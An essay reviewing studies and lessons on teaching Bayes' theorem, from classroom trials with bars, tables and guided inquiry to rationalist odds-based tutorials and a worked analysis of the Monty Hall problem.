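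Recent work in schools has looked more at how pupils use diagrams than at how well the courses work. Sirock, Bruckmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Wird die Vierfeldertafel oder das Baumdiagramm beim Einschätzen von Risiken präferiert?*, tracked the eye movements of 36 pupils while they solved problems with counts. Each pupil saw the information in two forms side by side, chosen from a tree, a two-by-two table and plain text. Pupils in grades 5, 6 and 10 generally preferred the tree, though many of those in grade 10 preferred the table. Hardly anyone chose the text over a diagram. The study is small, but if pupils do prefer trees, the double tree would be easier to introduce than the square.

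In a talk, Binder describes many pupils' less helpful habit of always drawing a table or always drawing a tree, whatever the problem. Critics have also said that pupils could end up following the steps for the double tree like a recipe. Binder replies that the steps were meant to show teachers how to bring counts into problems stated in probabilities, and that pupils should learn several methods and choose between them. Pupils also have trouble putting the numbers into words. They describe counts such as "560 of 700 girls are not in a sports club" correctly more often than proportions or probabilities, and they find joint probabilities in a tree especially hard. Binder recommends asking pupils which group is the whole and which is the part before they calculate.

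Binder also criticises the standard exam question, which pupils can solve by picking out three percentages and ignoring the story. One slide replaces all the words with "bla bla bla" and leaves only 2%, 80% and 10%. Binder would rather have pupils explain why the answer is so low and explore what happens when the numbers change. The calculation problems in the trial also had the standard form, with two possible conditions and one test with two possible results. All three numbers were given, so the students never had to find a base rate or notice that they needed one.

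## Classes in which students build the rule

In the tutorials and the German trial, students saw a method and then practised it. Some teachers instead give students a picture or a table, ask questions about it, and state the rule only after students have tried to work it out. Researchers have tried this for Bayes' theorem with bars and two-way tables. Most students worked out the steps of the calculation when guided by questions, but there is little evidence yet that they learned more than they would have from a teacher who explained the steps.

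### Bars in place of equations

In *Strategies for Using a Spatial Method to Promote Active Learning of Probability*, Starns, Cohen and colleagues (2021) tested whether students who had learned to solve problems with bars could then work out the equations. The bars come from the beam that one of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants invented. In one example, the police are looking for a witness who was driving a pickup truck. Of the local residents, 10% live in a rural community. Among these rural residents, 45% drive pickup trucks, compared with 10% of the other residents. The question is whether the witness probably lives in the rural community.

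On a scale where 100 cm stands for all the residents, the method goes like this:

1. Draw a 10 cm bar for the rural residents and a 90 cm bar for everyone else.
2. Shade 45% of the first bar, which is 4.5 cm, and 10% of the second, which is 9 cm.
3. Compare the shaded parts. The second is twice as long, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the witness lives elsewhere.

The length of each bar is a prior, the fraction shaded is a likelihood, and the shaded length is their product. As with the beam, dividing the first shaded length by the sum of both shaded lengths gives a probability instead of odds, here 4.5/13.5, or 1/3.

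A student can do all this by eye and get roughly the right answer without an equation. The drawing also shows updating. Before hearing about the truck, the student compares the whole bars, and the odds are 9 to 1 against the rural community. The news rules out everyone in the unshaded parts, so the student now compares only the shaded parts.

The team's earlier paper, *A visualization technique for Bayesian reasoning* (2018), compared the bars with direct teaching of the theorem. People who learned to use the bars from a short video were about as accurate as people trained to use the equation. People with no training did not improve as they worked through the problems. Starns and colleagues add that students are unlikely to work out a method from practice alone, even if they see the correct answer after each of dozens of problems.

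The bars may still have an advantage over the equation in the long run, since newcomers forget the equation quickly. But in 2021, Starns and colleagues wrote that how long people remember what they learn with the bars remained an open question.

### From bars to arithmetic

In the 2018 classroom sample, small groups of students tried to turn each step of the bar method into an equation, and more than 80% succeeded. But a group could succeed even if only one member knew how, and groups may have overheard one another. Starns and colleagues therefore tutored students one at a time.

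The first exercise had 22 students, after the researchers dropped a 23rd because the tutor gave away the mathematics. Each student learned to read and draw the bars, then got a worksheet about a class in which 10% of the students can read music. Of those who can, 45% own an instrument, and so do 20% of those who can't. The worksheet showed the finished bars. To show how to calculate where each shaded part ends and how many times longer one is than the other, the student filled in the numbers and chose whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide. The correct calculations are 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045, 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and 0.18/0.045 = 4.

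In the second exercise, with 29 new students, the tutor drew the bars step by step and explained each part. These students also answered the worksheet questions before learning about the bars.

| Correct steps | First exercise, after the bars | Second exercise, before the bars | Second exercise, after the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both multiplications | 73% | 59% | 76% |
| The comparison by division | 59% | 55% | 86% |
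| All the steps | 55% | 41% | 69% |

The "before" column matters most for judging the bars, because much of the help came from dividing the problem into steps. In the first exercise, only 14% of students had solved an ordinary problem with probabilities before training, compared with 55% on the worksheet. But the worksheet laid out the steps, which students had to find themselves in the ordinary problem. When the second group got the same kind of step-by-step questions without any training, 41% answered them all correctly.

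The rise from 41% to 69% is eight more students out of 29. It probably reflects a real improvement, but Starns and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could have come from practice. No comparison group answered the questions twice without learning the bars.

They say that the method lets students discover the equations "by analogy to a spatial solution method". This claim rests on the worksheet, where a student who knows that 45% of a 10 cm bar is shaded has to realise that the matching arithmetic is 0.45 × 0.10, and one who sees one shaded part fit into another four times has to realise that this means division. These are real discoveries, since the tutor had not mentioned the arithmetic. But the students did not have to decide which quantities to calculate, or write a general formula.

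The students also never had to build the theorem's usual denominator. The researchers asked only for odds, which need no sum, so a student could get every step right without thinking to add the two shaded lengths. Many beginners have trouble with that addition, and the researchers didn't test the probability version, so we don't know whether the bars would lead beginners to the long formula.

All 29 students in the second exercise drew the bars correctly, and all but two estimated the odds accurately from their drawing, so those who failed the arithmetic had usually understood the picture. Almost none of them got the arithmetic right on a second try with a clearer diagram. Before the training, only about half the students had correctly answered every question about two planks cut down to a percentage of their length. Some of the difficulty is evidently in turning lengths and percentages into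 arithmetic rather than in probability.

In *The Effect of Visualization on Students’ Understanding of Probability Concepts*, Vargas, Starns and colleagues (2025) later tested the bars over a longer period in a college course on statistics for psychology. They compared students who learned with and without the bars. The bar group answered more accurately on the long-term test, but had also been more accurate before the training, so the bars may not explain the difference on that test. Students who were anxious about mathematics or rated themselves as poor with numbers did better with the bars. This is encouraging because counts presented in text often help such students least.

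### A class that starts from tables

Yu and Ebeling designed a lesson for an introductory statistics course at a small American college. It uses Process Oriented Guided Inquiry Learning, in which groups work through a sequence of questions while the teacher walks around and helps. The four members of each group act as manager, calculator, recorder and communicator. The lesson is a 14-page packet in three parts.

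In the first part, students guess what percentage of positive HIV tests come from infected people, then check their guess against a completed table of 1,000 people. Nine of the 10 infected people and 150 of the 990 others test positive, so the answer is 9/159, or about 6%.

The second part, "Discovering Bayes' Theorem", gives students an empty table and three percentages: 20% of people have flu, the test detects 90% of cases, and 85% of people without flu test negative. Students first predict whether a positive result will mean more or less than it did for HIV. Filling in the table for 1,000 people gives 180 true positives and 120 false ones, so the probability of flu after a positive test is 180/300, or 60%. The tests have the same accuracy in both parts, so almost all of the difference between 6% for HIV and 60% for flu comes from the base rate. This is a good contrast to show students,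 because many in the German trial didn't know which way a change in the base rate moves the answer.

The last part moves from medicine to a description of Steve, who is shy, tidy and fond of detail. Students decide whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. The next question is whether they considered how many librarians and farmers there are. Suppose there are 20 farmers for every librarian, and the description fits half of all librarians and a tenth of farmers. Out of 10 librarians and 200 farmers, it fits 5 librarians and 20 farmers, so the probability that Steve is a librarian is 5/25, or 20%. Unlike in the flu problem, students start by giving an opinion and have to see that the base rate is missing. But the follow-up question gives this away, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have noticed it themselves.

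Yu and Ebeling rightly put "discover" in quotation marks when they describe what students do. Before the groups started, the teachers had reviewed conditional probability and explained that data update prior probabilities. The table in the second part of the packet has the same layout as the completed one in the first. Students still have to work out how the cells are related, but they don't have to decide which cells the table needs.

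To evaluate the lesson, two professors each taught one section with the packet in autumn 2024 and one with a lecture in spring 2025. Both semesters used the same homework and exam questions on Bayes' theorem. Complete data came from 48 students who used the packet and 46 who had the lecture.

| | Guided inquiry | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on the topic | 140 minutes | 110 minutes |
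| Estimated exam score | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Perfect scores | 31% | 28% |
| Estimated share highly satisfied | 51% | 63% |

The observed difference in exam scores is far too small to matter, but the estimates are uncertain enough that either method could have a modest advantage. The satisfaction ratings are hard to compare because one group rated the group work and the other rated the lecture and slides.

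Several features of the study would tend to hide a difference between the two methods. The lecture classes also did a worksheet in groups, and everyone prepared for the exam with the same homework. More than a quarter of students got full marks, so the exam could not distinguish among them. However, the inquiry classes spent about half an hour longer on the topic, which should have helped them. Students were not randomly assigned, and the two methods were used in different semesters, so differences between the classes could also have affected the result.

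The exam came soon after the lesson and had only a few questions on the theorem. As Yu and Ebeling note, it doesn't measure how long students remember the material or whether they can use it elsewhere. It also doesn't show whether students who built the table were better at explaining the formula or revising an opinion, which are the main reasons for teaching this way.

### Trying first and learning afterwards

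Research on other topics suggests that those are the right outcomes to measure. The education researcher Manu Kapur developed a method called productive failure, in which students attempt a problem they don't yet know how to solve before a teacher explains the standard solution. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment with 133 ninth-graders in Singapore. Some classes first spent 40 minutes inventing a formula to measure how consistently three football players scored goals. Each player averaged 14 goals a year, with a low of 9 and a high of 19, so students could not tell them apart by the average or the range.

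The groups came up with about six ideas each, but none found a formula that worked well, such as the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of spread. The teacher then compared their ideas and taught the standard deviation. On a test the next day, these pupils understood the concept better than pupils who had been taught first and were better at adapting it to a new kind of problem, but they were no better at calculating a standard deviation.

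Kapur and Roll report a similar pattern in a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, which covered 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. Trying first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to put the average student ahead of about 64% of those who were taught first. The gain was larger in lessons that followed Kapur's design principles closely. Again, students who tried first were no better at carrying out procedures. If Yu and Ebeling's exam mainly tested calculation, a benefit of this kind could have been missing from the scores.

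The order does not suit everyone. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) ran two randomised experiments on energy efficiency with Year 5 pupils, and those who were taught first did better. Sinha and Kapur also found that teaching first worked better for children in the second to fifth grades. Kapur and Roll say the method can work at all levels of ability, but a 2023 study, *Prior math achievement and inventive production predict learning from productive failure*, links success with it to earlier achievement in mathematics. (That alone doesn't mean weaker students would do better with direct teaching, since they may learn less from that too.)

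It is also unclear why trying first helps. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel point out that there is no conclusive evidence that attempting to generate solutions causes the benefit. Students might gain as much from any activity that draws their attention to the right features of the problem before the lesson.

In each successful version, a teacher eventually explains the answer. Richard Mayer, in a 2004 review, and Louis Alfieri and colleagues, in a 2011 meta-analysis, concluded that discovery works better with guidance than without it. Yu and Ebeling report that in statistics teaching, small-group work has often improved achievement, while the average effect of inquiry-based lessons has often been small or indistinguishable from zero.

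No published trial appears to have tested productive failure on conditional probability or Bayes' theorem, and success with the standard deviation may not carry over. Kapur and Roll say that students should be able to judge their own attempts by intuition. Students can see that one footballer is more erratic than another, so they can tell when a formula ranks the players wrongly. But someone who thinks a positive test means a 90% chance of disease will find nothing wrong with a formula that gives 90%. A lesson on Bayes' theorem would need another way to show students that their formula is wrong, such as a table of counts or a simulation. Yu and Ebeling's HIV and flu examples could be a good start, because a formula that ignores the base rate gives the same answer for both.

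### Is the subject too hard for beginners?

In *Bayes for Beginners* (1997), the statistician David Moore argued against building a first statistics course on Bayesian methods. His two main reasons concerned usefulness and difficulty.

At the time, few people used Bayesian methods. In a survey of 103 statisticians at US Department of Energy laboratories, only four named a Bayesian technique among the three most important to their work. Teaching these methods left less time for ones that students would encounter in their own fields.

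Moore's other reason was that Bayesian reasoning depends on conditional probability, which beginners find especially hard. Standard statistics can be taught by asking "What would happen if we did this many times?", and students can find out with coins or a computer. Moore illustrated the difference with two questions:

- A balanced coin is tossed 10 times. What is the probability of exactly four heads?
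- A balanced coin is tossed 10 times, and someone tells you there were at least two heads. What is the probability of exactly four?

There are 1,024 possible sequences, and 210 of them have four heads, so the first answer is 210/1,024, or 20.5%. The information in the second question rules out the 11 sequences with no heads or one head, so the second answer is 210/1,013, or 20.7%. The answers are almost the same, but the second question requires a new denominator. Moore thought standard statistics could be taught with questions of the first kind, but that Bayesian statistics needed the second kind.

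Jim Albert, who had written a Bayesian textbook for beginners, disagreed, arguing that standard statistics also relies on conditional probability. A p-value, for example, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a particular hypothesis is true. Moore replied that supposing a hypothesis is true is like supposing that a coin is balanced, and is easier than taking account of something that has happened.

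Moore is probably right about which question is harder, given how much trouble people have with denominators and with Falk's urn. But students still need conditional probability even if a course leaves it out. A student who reads a p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true has transposed the conditional, and will find it hard to see the mistake without knowing the difference between P(E|H) and P(H|E). Moore accepted that users of standard methods often confuse the two, but doubted that people who state a Bayesian conclusion correctly understand it any better.

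Moore also accepted that a teacher could introduce the theorem very carefully with two-way tables, and cited work by Albert and by Allan Rossman and Thomas Short as examples. Yu and Ebeling use such tables to turn a screening problem into a question about what happens when 1,000 people take a test. That question is close to the kind Moore preferred, and a class could simulate it. This approach works less well for beliefs about a single case or an unknown quantity, where there may be no population to count.

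The argument about usefulness has weakened since 1997. Moore had said he would support teaching Bayesian methods to beginners if they became standard, and Yu and Ebeling describe growing use of these methods in machine learning, medicine and the social sciences. Other teachers fit updating into a single class. Gwendolyn Eadie and colleagues use counts of sweets, and Mine Dogucu and colleagues have trainee teachers state a prior and revise it with an app.

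Exam scores in the low 80s suggest that first-year students, including those not taking a science degree, can learn to solve problems with the theorem in two or three hours. The scores don't show whether Moore's main claim is correct, that Bayesian reasoning is harder to understand than standard statistics. To test that, researchers would have to teach both to similar beginners for the same amount of time, then ask them to do the calculations and explain their conclusions.

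## Lessons in odds

For more than twenty years, an online community whose members call themselves rationalists has taught Bayes' theorem outside schools and universities. They gather on the forum LessWrong and at local meetups. They hope to change how people reason, and want them to use the theorem on everyday questions as well as screening tests. Many of them now prefer odds to counts. Odds make the arithmetic much easier, but hardly anyone has measured what the lessons achieve.

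### From counts to odds

The community's best-known lesson is *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, which LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2003. Yudkowsky starts with the mammography problem and, following Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, restates it in counts. He knew that about half of people still get the answer wrong with counts, so he added other problems and explanations. In one problem, 40% of the plastic eggs in a barrel contain pearls, and 30% of those eggs are blue, compared with 10% of the empty ones. Out of 100 eggs, 12 are blue and contain a pearl, while 6 are blue and empty, so the probability that a blue egg contains a pearl is 12/18, or 67%.

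Yudkowsky expects beginners to answer 30%, or 20% if they subtract one rate from the other. He compares them to second-graders who hear that 18 people got on a bus and then seven more got on, and conclude that the driver is 25 years old. The children can tell they are supposed to do something with the numbers, but they haven't connected the arithmetic to the question.

Odds come late in the essay, as "a fun trick for simplifying the bookkeeping". A woman with a 1% prior probability of cancer tests positive on three independent tests, whose likelihood ratios are 25:3, 18:1 and 7:2. Her posterior odds are

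1:99 × 25:3 × 18:1 × 7:2 = 3,150:594,

which is a probability of 84%. With the long formula, she would have to go through the whole calculation three times.

Yudkowsky now considers the essay obsolete. Its replacement is a guide on Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations. The guide's main page, *Bayes' rule: Guide*, by alexei, Rogstad and Yudkowsky, lists its intended readers as professionals who use statistics, programmers who work in machine learning, and human beings. On Arbital, the trick has become the main method. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* begins with an invented disease that affects 20% of patients. A test strip turns black for 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, and a sick patient is three times as likely to turn the strip black, so

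1:4 × 3:1 = 3:4.

Three of every seven patients with a black strip, or 43%, are sick. The long formula gives the same answer, 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18/0.42, but is much harder to work out in one's head.

Arbital uses a waterfall to explain why learners can simplify the ratios to 1:4 and 3:1 before multiplying them. At the top, 20 gallons of red water and 80 gallons of blue water flow past each second. The pool at the bottom receives 90% of the red water and 30% of the blue. Doubling both streams or halving both percentages would change the amount of water in the pool but not its colour.

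Learners who use odds don't have to find P(E) before multiplying, but to turn 3:4 into a probability they must still add 3 and 4 at the end. A learner who forgets will read 3:4 as 75%, the same mistake as answering 46% in the Down syndrome problem. Comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital page, *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, suggest that this is a real risk. One reader was used to treating every line between two numbers as "divided by", and another wanted a clearer distinction between odds, probability and "chance".

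### What odds hide

Odds also work with more than two hypotheses. In another of Arbital's problems, half the coins in a bathtub are fair, a third land heads 25% of the time, and a sixth land heads 75% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses heads, tails, heads. The prior odds are 3:2:1. Each head multiplies them by 2:1:3 and each tail by 2:3:1, so the posterior odds are

3:2:1 × 2:1:3 × 2:3:1 × 2:1:3 = 24:6:9.

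The probability that the coin is fair is 24/39, or 62%. The last step is valid because every coin in the bathtub belongs to one of the three types.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule: Odds form* has a murder mystery in which this condition fails. The prior probabilities are 80% for Green, 8% for White and 4% for Mustard, which leaves 8% for everyone else. The murderer used a wrench, and the three suspects would have done so with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 30%. The odds are therefore

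20:2:1 × 2:3:1 = 40:6:1.

These odds are correct whatever is true of the other suspects. But a student who divides 40 by 47 and concludes that Green is 85% likely to be guilty has assumed that nobody else could have done it. If the unnamed suspects would certainly have used a wrench, Green's probability is only about 75%. In a screening problem, "sick" and "healthy" cover every case, so students who practise only on such problems may never learn to check for missing possibilities.

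The likelihood ratio for a positive result also does not determine the ratio for a negative one. A test that is positive for 60% of sick people and 20% of healthy people has the same 3:1 ratio as Arbital's black strip. But a negative result has a ratio of 10:70, or 1:7, on the strip and 40:80, or 1:2, on the other test. One Arbital reader mixed up the two tests and could not see why 1:2 and 1:7 differed.

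### A cancelled date and a missing plot

Arbital also applies odds to questions that come without numbers. A woman testing an early version of the guide had a date with a man a dating site rated a 96% match, and he cancelled without explanation. From experience, she put the odds that such a match was desirable at 2:5. She thought undesirable men were three times as likely to cancel like this, so the odds fell to 2:15, or an 88% chance that he was undesirable. She decided not to pursue him.

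All these numbers were guesses, but the decision did not depend on exact values. If undesirable men were only twice as likely to cancel, the probability would still be 83%. The woman also had to choose a prior and notice that the theorem applied. People solving the screening problems never have to do either.

Arbital's other example uses no numbers. In 1942, the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested that they were waiting for a coordinated attack. But a lack of sabotage is more probable if there is no plot than if there is one. The likelihood ratio is below 1, so the evidence should have made Warren less suspicious, however suspicious he was to begin with. *Inductive Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the general idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining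 its competitors.

Arbital cites Philip Tetlock's research on "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at predicting events, as some evidence that understanding the rule improves judgement. Many of them know the theorem but rarely calculate with it, and they revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. This is weak evidence for the lessons, because people who are good with numbers may forecast better anyway and also be more likely to have learned the theorem.

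### A lesson for olympiad students

Gavin Leech's *Lesson plan* is for teenagers from mathematics and science olympiads at ESPR, a European summer camp on rationality. The lesson lasts about an hour and begins with a vote on a screening problem. In the group being screened, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 90% of those with cancer and 9% of those without. Students vote on the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer, choosing from "not enough info", 1%, 9%, 48% and 91%. The correct answer is 0.009/0.0981, or about 9%.

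Leech predicts that most students will say about 91%, but the published table for the votes is empty. The vote would also be weak evidence of how students reason. The correct answer is almost equal to the false-positive rate, so a student could get it right by copying a number from the question. Students could reach 91% by subtracting the false-positive rate from 100%, or they could transpose the conditional, get 90%, and pick 91% because 90% was not on the list. The vote probably still works well as an opening. Leech follows it by telling the class that only about 20% of doctors get such problems right, and concludes that intelligent people aren't automatically rational.

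Leech then turns to areas, drawing overlapping shapes and suggesting that students read the bar in P(A|B) as "zoom", because they look only at what is inside B. The class then compares the fraction of ESPR participants who are olympiad students with the fraction of olympiad students who have been to ESPR. Students know these fractions are very different, so the example may help them avoid confusing P(A|B) with P(B|A).

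The proof is the usual one, which equates the two ways of writing P(A and B). Students notice that the definition of conditional probability needs P(B) to be above zero. Up to this point, A and B are only areas. Leech then changes the letters to H and E and tells the class that they are leaving mathematics for "the wastelands of philosophy". This break is helpful because updating needs a defence that the proof does not supply.

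Students practise by identifying H and E in several stories. One is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds, Newton's predicted 0.87, and the measurement was 1.98. Leech calculates that this result was about 100 million times as probable under Einstein's theory, so the prior hardly matters. With a likelihood ratio of 10, as in the mammogram problem, it matters a great deal. (The huge ratio assumes that the astronomers had judged their measurement errors correctly.)

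Another story is the case of Sally Clark, an English mother whom a court wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. In Leech's version, an expert witness puts the chance of two natural cot deaths at 1 in 73 million and treats this as the chance that she is innocent. Students instead compare the two explanations:

- In such families, the chance of a first cot death is 1/8,500, and the chance of a second after the first is 1/400. Together they make 1 in 3.4 million.
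- The chance that a mother murders her first baby is 1/320,000, and the chance that she then murders the second is 1/100. Together they make 1 in 32 million.

Both explanations predict two dead babies, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the odds stay at roughly 9 to 1 in favour of innocence. The exercise shows well why a small probability means little until we compare it with the alternative. But the odds cover only the two listed explanations, so Leech has to tell students to ignore the possibility of one natural death and one murder.

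Leech then presents common biases as errors in the calculation. Base-rate neglect means leaving out the prior. Confirmation bias means overestimating how well a favoured hypothesis predicts the evidence, and underestimating how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Leech's remedies are to ask for the base rate first, ask for the likelihood ratio instead of the likelihood, change one's mind a little at a time, and sometimes write down a probability and score it later. Leech expects people to use the theorem without calculating in more than 99% of cases.

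The lesson has a long section on objections, which is unusual for an introduction. The theorem doesn't explain where the first prior comes from, exact calculations are often impractical, and nobody can assign a likelihood to a hypothesis they haven't thought of. Leech gives a 98% probability that Bayesian methods are usually useful, but only 25% that they amount to a complete theory of rationality whose open problems can all be fixed.

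In the second vote, a better mammogram has a false-positive rate of only 1%. The probability of cancer after a positive result is now 0.009/0.0189, or 48%. Leech tells students that they are no more intelligent than they were an hour ago, and that the difference is "this one equation you have installed". This vote is a better test than the first because 48% doesn't appear in the question. But 48% was an option in the first vote, and only one number in the problem has changed. A good result would show that students could repeat a calculation soon after seeing it. It would not show whether they reason better without calculating, which is Leech's main aim, or whether they will remember the equation. In the trials of short tutorials, newcomers forgot the formula faster than methods based on counts.

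### Worlds with weights

An appendix to Leech's plan contains notes on another teacher's version of the lesson, which replaces the equation with possible worlds. Mihaly, the other teacher, starts with 10,000 women, then considers a single woman and two worlds, one in which she has cancer and one in which she is healthy. Each world gets a weight proportional to its probability. In this version, the test's false-positive rate is 10%.

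| | Cancer world | Healthy world |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the test | 1 | 99 |
| Chance of a positive test | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight after a positive test | 0.9 | 9.9 |

The cancer world now has 0.9 of a total weight of 10.8, so the probability of cancer is 8.3%.

The weights are odds, but the picture gives the denominator an obvious meaning, the total weight of the remaining worlds. And because the method doesn't need a population, it suits beliefs about a single case. Mihaly also uses it for a three-coin problem almost the same as Arbital's. If we knew nothing about a coin, there would be a world for every possible chance of heads, and a curve would replace the table. Bayes solved this problem with his table and balls, though the notes stop before the calculation.

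### Bigfoot at summer camp

In *Bayes For Everyone*, Brandon Hendrickson, a teacher who wants to bring the theorem to ordinary schoolchildren, starts with a perfectly thrown football that flies out of a bush. A friend looks and reports that the thrower is either a professional player or a maths teacher. The United States has about 1,500 professional players, and Hendrickson assumes they can all throw like this. It also has 1.5 million maths teachers, of whom perhaps 1% can. That makes 1,500 players and 15,000 teachers who could have made the throw, so the probability that the thrower is a player is 1,500/16,500, or about 9%.

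Children work this out with a "Bayes box", a version of the unit square that Hendrickson takes from 3Blue1Brown. In 3Blue1Brown's own lesson, learners turn the picture into a formula before they are shown the formula. Hendrickson adds colours, such as green for the explanation the child hopes is true and red for the other. The football example is a poor fit for the box because, in a square 10 cm wide, the players' strip would be only a tenth of a millimetre across. Students in the German trial had the same problem with small base rates, but less severely.

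Hendrickson thinks the bigger problem is that children have no reason to care about mammograms. He argues that many adults learned the theorem to win arguments about how the world works, and that children enjoy such arguments too. His online summer camps therefore start with Bigfoot and cover sea monsters, UFOs, psychic powers and ghosts in later years. Two people who disagree about a ghost can draw a box together to see whether they differ over the prior (the position of the vertical line) or the strength of the evidence (the height of the shading). Hendrickson thinks this is the most valuable use of the theorem, and would teach it before other lessons in open-mindedness.

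Hendrickson's science adviser warned him that Bayesian reasoning can become "confirmation bias on steroids". Some readers similarly objected that people without good data use the theorem to make their prejudices look scientific. Others replied that a prejudice is easier to examine once someone writes it down as a prior. Both effects are plausible, and neither side offered evidence about which is more common among people who have learned the theorem.

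A reader who worked in schools doubted that the approach would reach children who have difficult home lives or no interest in academic subjects. Hendrickson acknowledges that his students tend to be gifted or hyperactive. Another reader pointed out that the friend in the football story may have mentioned players only because that was the first guess. If so, the friend was naming the wrong guess alongside the right answer, and the thrower is almost certainly a teacher. As with the three cards in the hat, the answer depends on how we got our information. Hendrickson has begun trying the method but reports no test results.

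### Reports from learners

The available evidence about results is mostly anecdotal. One anecdote comes from a discussion of *shortest goddamn bayes guide ever*, a LessWrong post that reduces the odds method to a few lines that look like computer code. The reader writes down odds for "yep" and "nope", then multiplies each side by the chance of each clue if that side is true. In the example, a camper starts with odds of 1:100 of meeting a bear. Something scratches the tent (20:50), flips it over (10:1) and looks exactly like a bear (95:1). The odds are now 19:5 in favour of a bear. A commenter pointed out that each chance should take account of the earlier clues, since an animal that has just scratched the tent may be more likely to flip it.

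A meetup organiser praised the post and reported that when he asks a room of people at a LessWrong meetup to write down Bayes' theorem, fewer than half can do it. He admitted to getting the theorem wrong himself the first time he used it in public. The organiser finds odds easier because each line has only two numbers, while the long formula uses four numbers in six places. (A 13-year-old commenter disagreed and found the post more confusing than the formula.)

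Another commenter replied that writing the formula isn't the skill that matters. The commenter often uses Bayesian methods at work and has made a video game about them, but would need a minute or two to derive the formula. Someone who can derive it might still fail the organiser's test, and someone who can't solve a screening problem might pass.

The organiser's report shows that people can join a community that prizes the theorem without learning to write it down. He suggests that newcomers come for the essays or the company, and that nobody tests them. But he doesn't say how many people or meetups were involved, and we don't know how many people had read any of the lessons, so we can't tell whether the lessons fail. He invited others to try the mammogram problem at their own meetups, which would be a better test, especially if they also gave it to similar people who had never studied the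 theorem. Researchers could also compare odds directly with counts, since none of the main trials of short courses tested odds.

Success stories have the opposite weakness, because people who give up are less likely to write about it. The most detailed is *I Finally Worked Through Bayes' Theorem (Personal Achievement)* by keltan, who did not know what a fraction meant in early 2022 and reached the theorem about two years later. The post records every step of keltan's reasoning on problems from the chatbot Claude. In one problem, a village of 100 people has 10 witches and 20 black cat owners, and 8 people are both. From these counts, keltan correctly calculated that 8/20, or 40%, of the cat owners are witches.

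In the next question, 10% of villagers are witches, and 70% of witches and 10% of other villagers own black cats. For the denominator, keltan used the earlier question's figure of 20% for villagers with cats, and got 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 35%. But under the new percentages, only 7% + 9% = 16% of villagers own cats, so the answer should be 7/16, or 44%. The mistake came partly from the question, which described the same village with figures that did not match the old ones. Claude accepted the arithmetic but asked where the 20% had come from.

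Before that, keltan had noticed that the 10% for other villagers was still unused, and found this confusing. Keltan was right to be confused, because that number belongs in the missing denominator. With odds, keltan would have needed it from the start to calculate 1:9 × 7:1 = 7:9.

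## Monty Hall and the mathematically strong

Keltan was a beginner who got stuck on the denominator. People with strong mathematical training can follow the proof of the theorem on first reading, but the Monty Hall problem gives some reason to doubt that they will use it without lessons. When a magazine printed the answer in 1990, thousands of readers, many of them with doctorates, wrote in to say it was wrong.

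The problem is named after the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat, then offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

Switching doors wins two times in three if the host always opens an unchosen door with a goat behind it, and picks at random when both unchosen doors have goats. Most people think switching makes no difference, because two doors are left and the car is behind one of them.

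### Three likelihoods

The evidence is that the host opened door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, so the likelihood is 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so the likelihood is 1. If the car is behind door 3, he would never have opened it, so the likelihood is 0.

| Car behind | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
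| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, which is P(E), and dividing each by 1/2 gives the posteriors. In odds, the calculation is 1:1:1 × 1:2:0 = 1:2:0.

*Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson, 2015) uses these likelihoods to explain why the probability of door 2 changes and that of door 1 doesn't. Overall, the host opens door 3 half the time. He also opens it half the time when the car is behind door 1, so his opening it is no evidence for or against door 1. When the car is behind door 2, he is twice as likely to open door 3 as he is overall, so the probability of door 2 doubles.

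### A host who opens a door at random

Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is. He opens one of the two unchosen doors at random, and it happens to be door 3, with a goat behind it. The likelihood of this is 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so the two doors are now equally probable and switching makes no difference.

The table shows what happens in 600 games in which the contestant picks door 1.

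| Car behind | Games | Knowing host opens door 3 | Forgetful host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Door 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 200 | 0 | 100 (reveals the car) |

With the knowing host, the contestant sees a goat behind door 3 in 300 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 200 of them. With the forgetful host, the contestant sees a goat there in 200 games, and the car is behind door 2 in 100 of them. The contestant sees the same thing in both cases, but the chance that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3 with the knowing host and 1/2 with the forgetful one.

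This is a problem for the most popular explanation of the puzzle, which is that the contestant's door started with a 1/3 chance and opening another door can't change that. The same argument would wrongly give 1/3 for the forgetful host. A forgetful host always reveals a goat if the contestant has picked the car, but only half the time otherwise. Seeing a goat is therefore evidence that the contestant picked the car, and raises the odds of that from 1:2 to 1:1.

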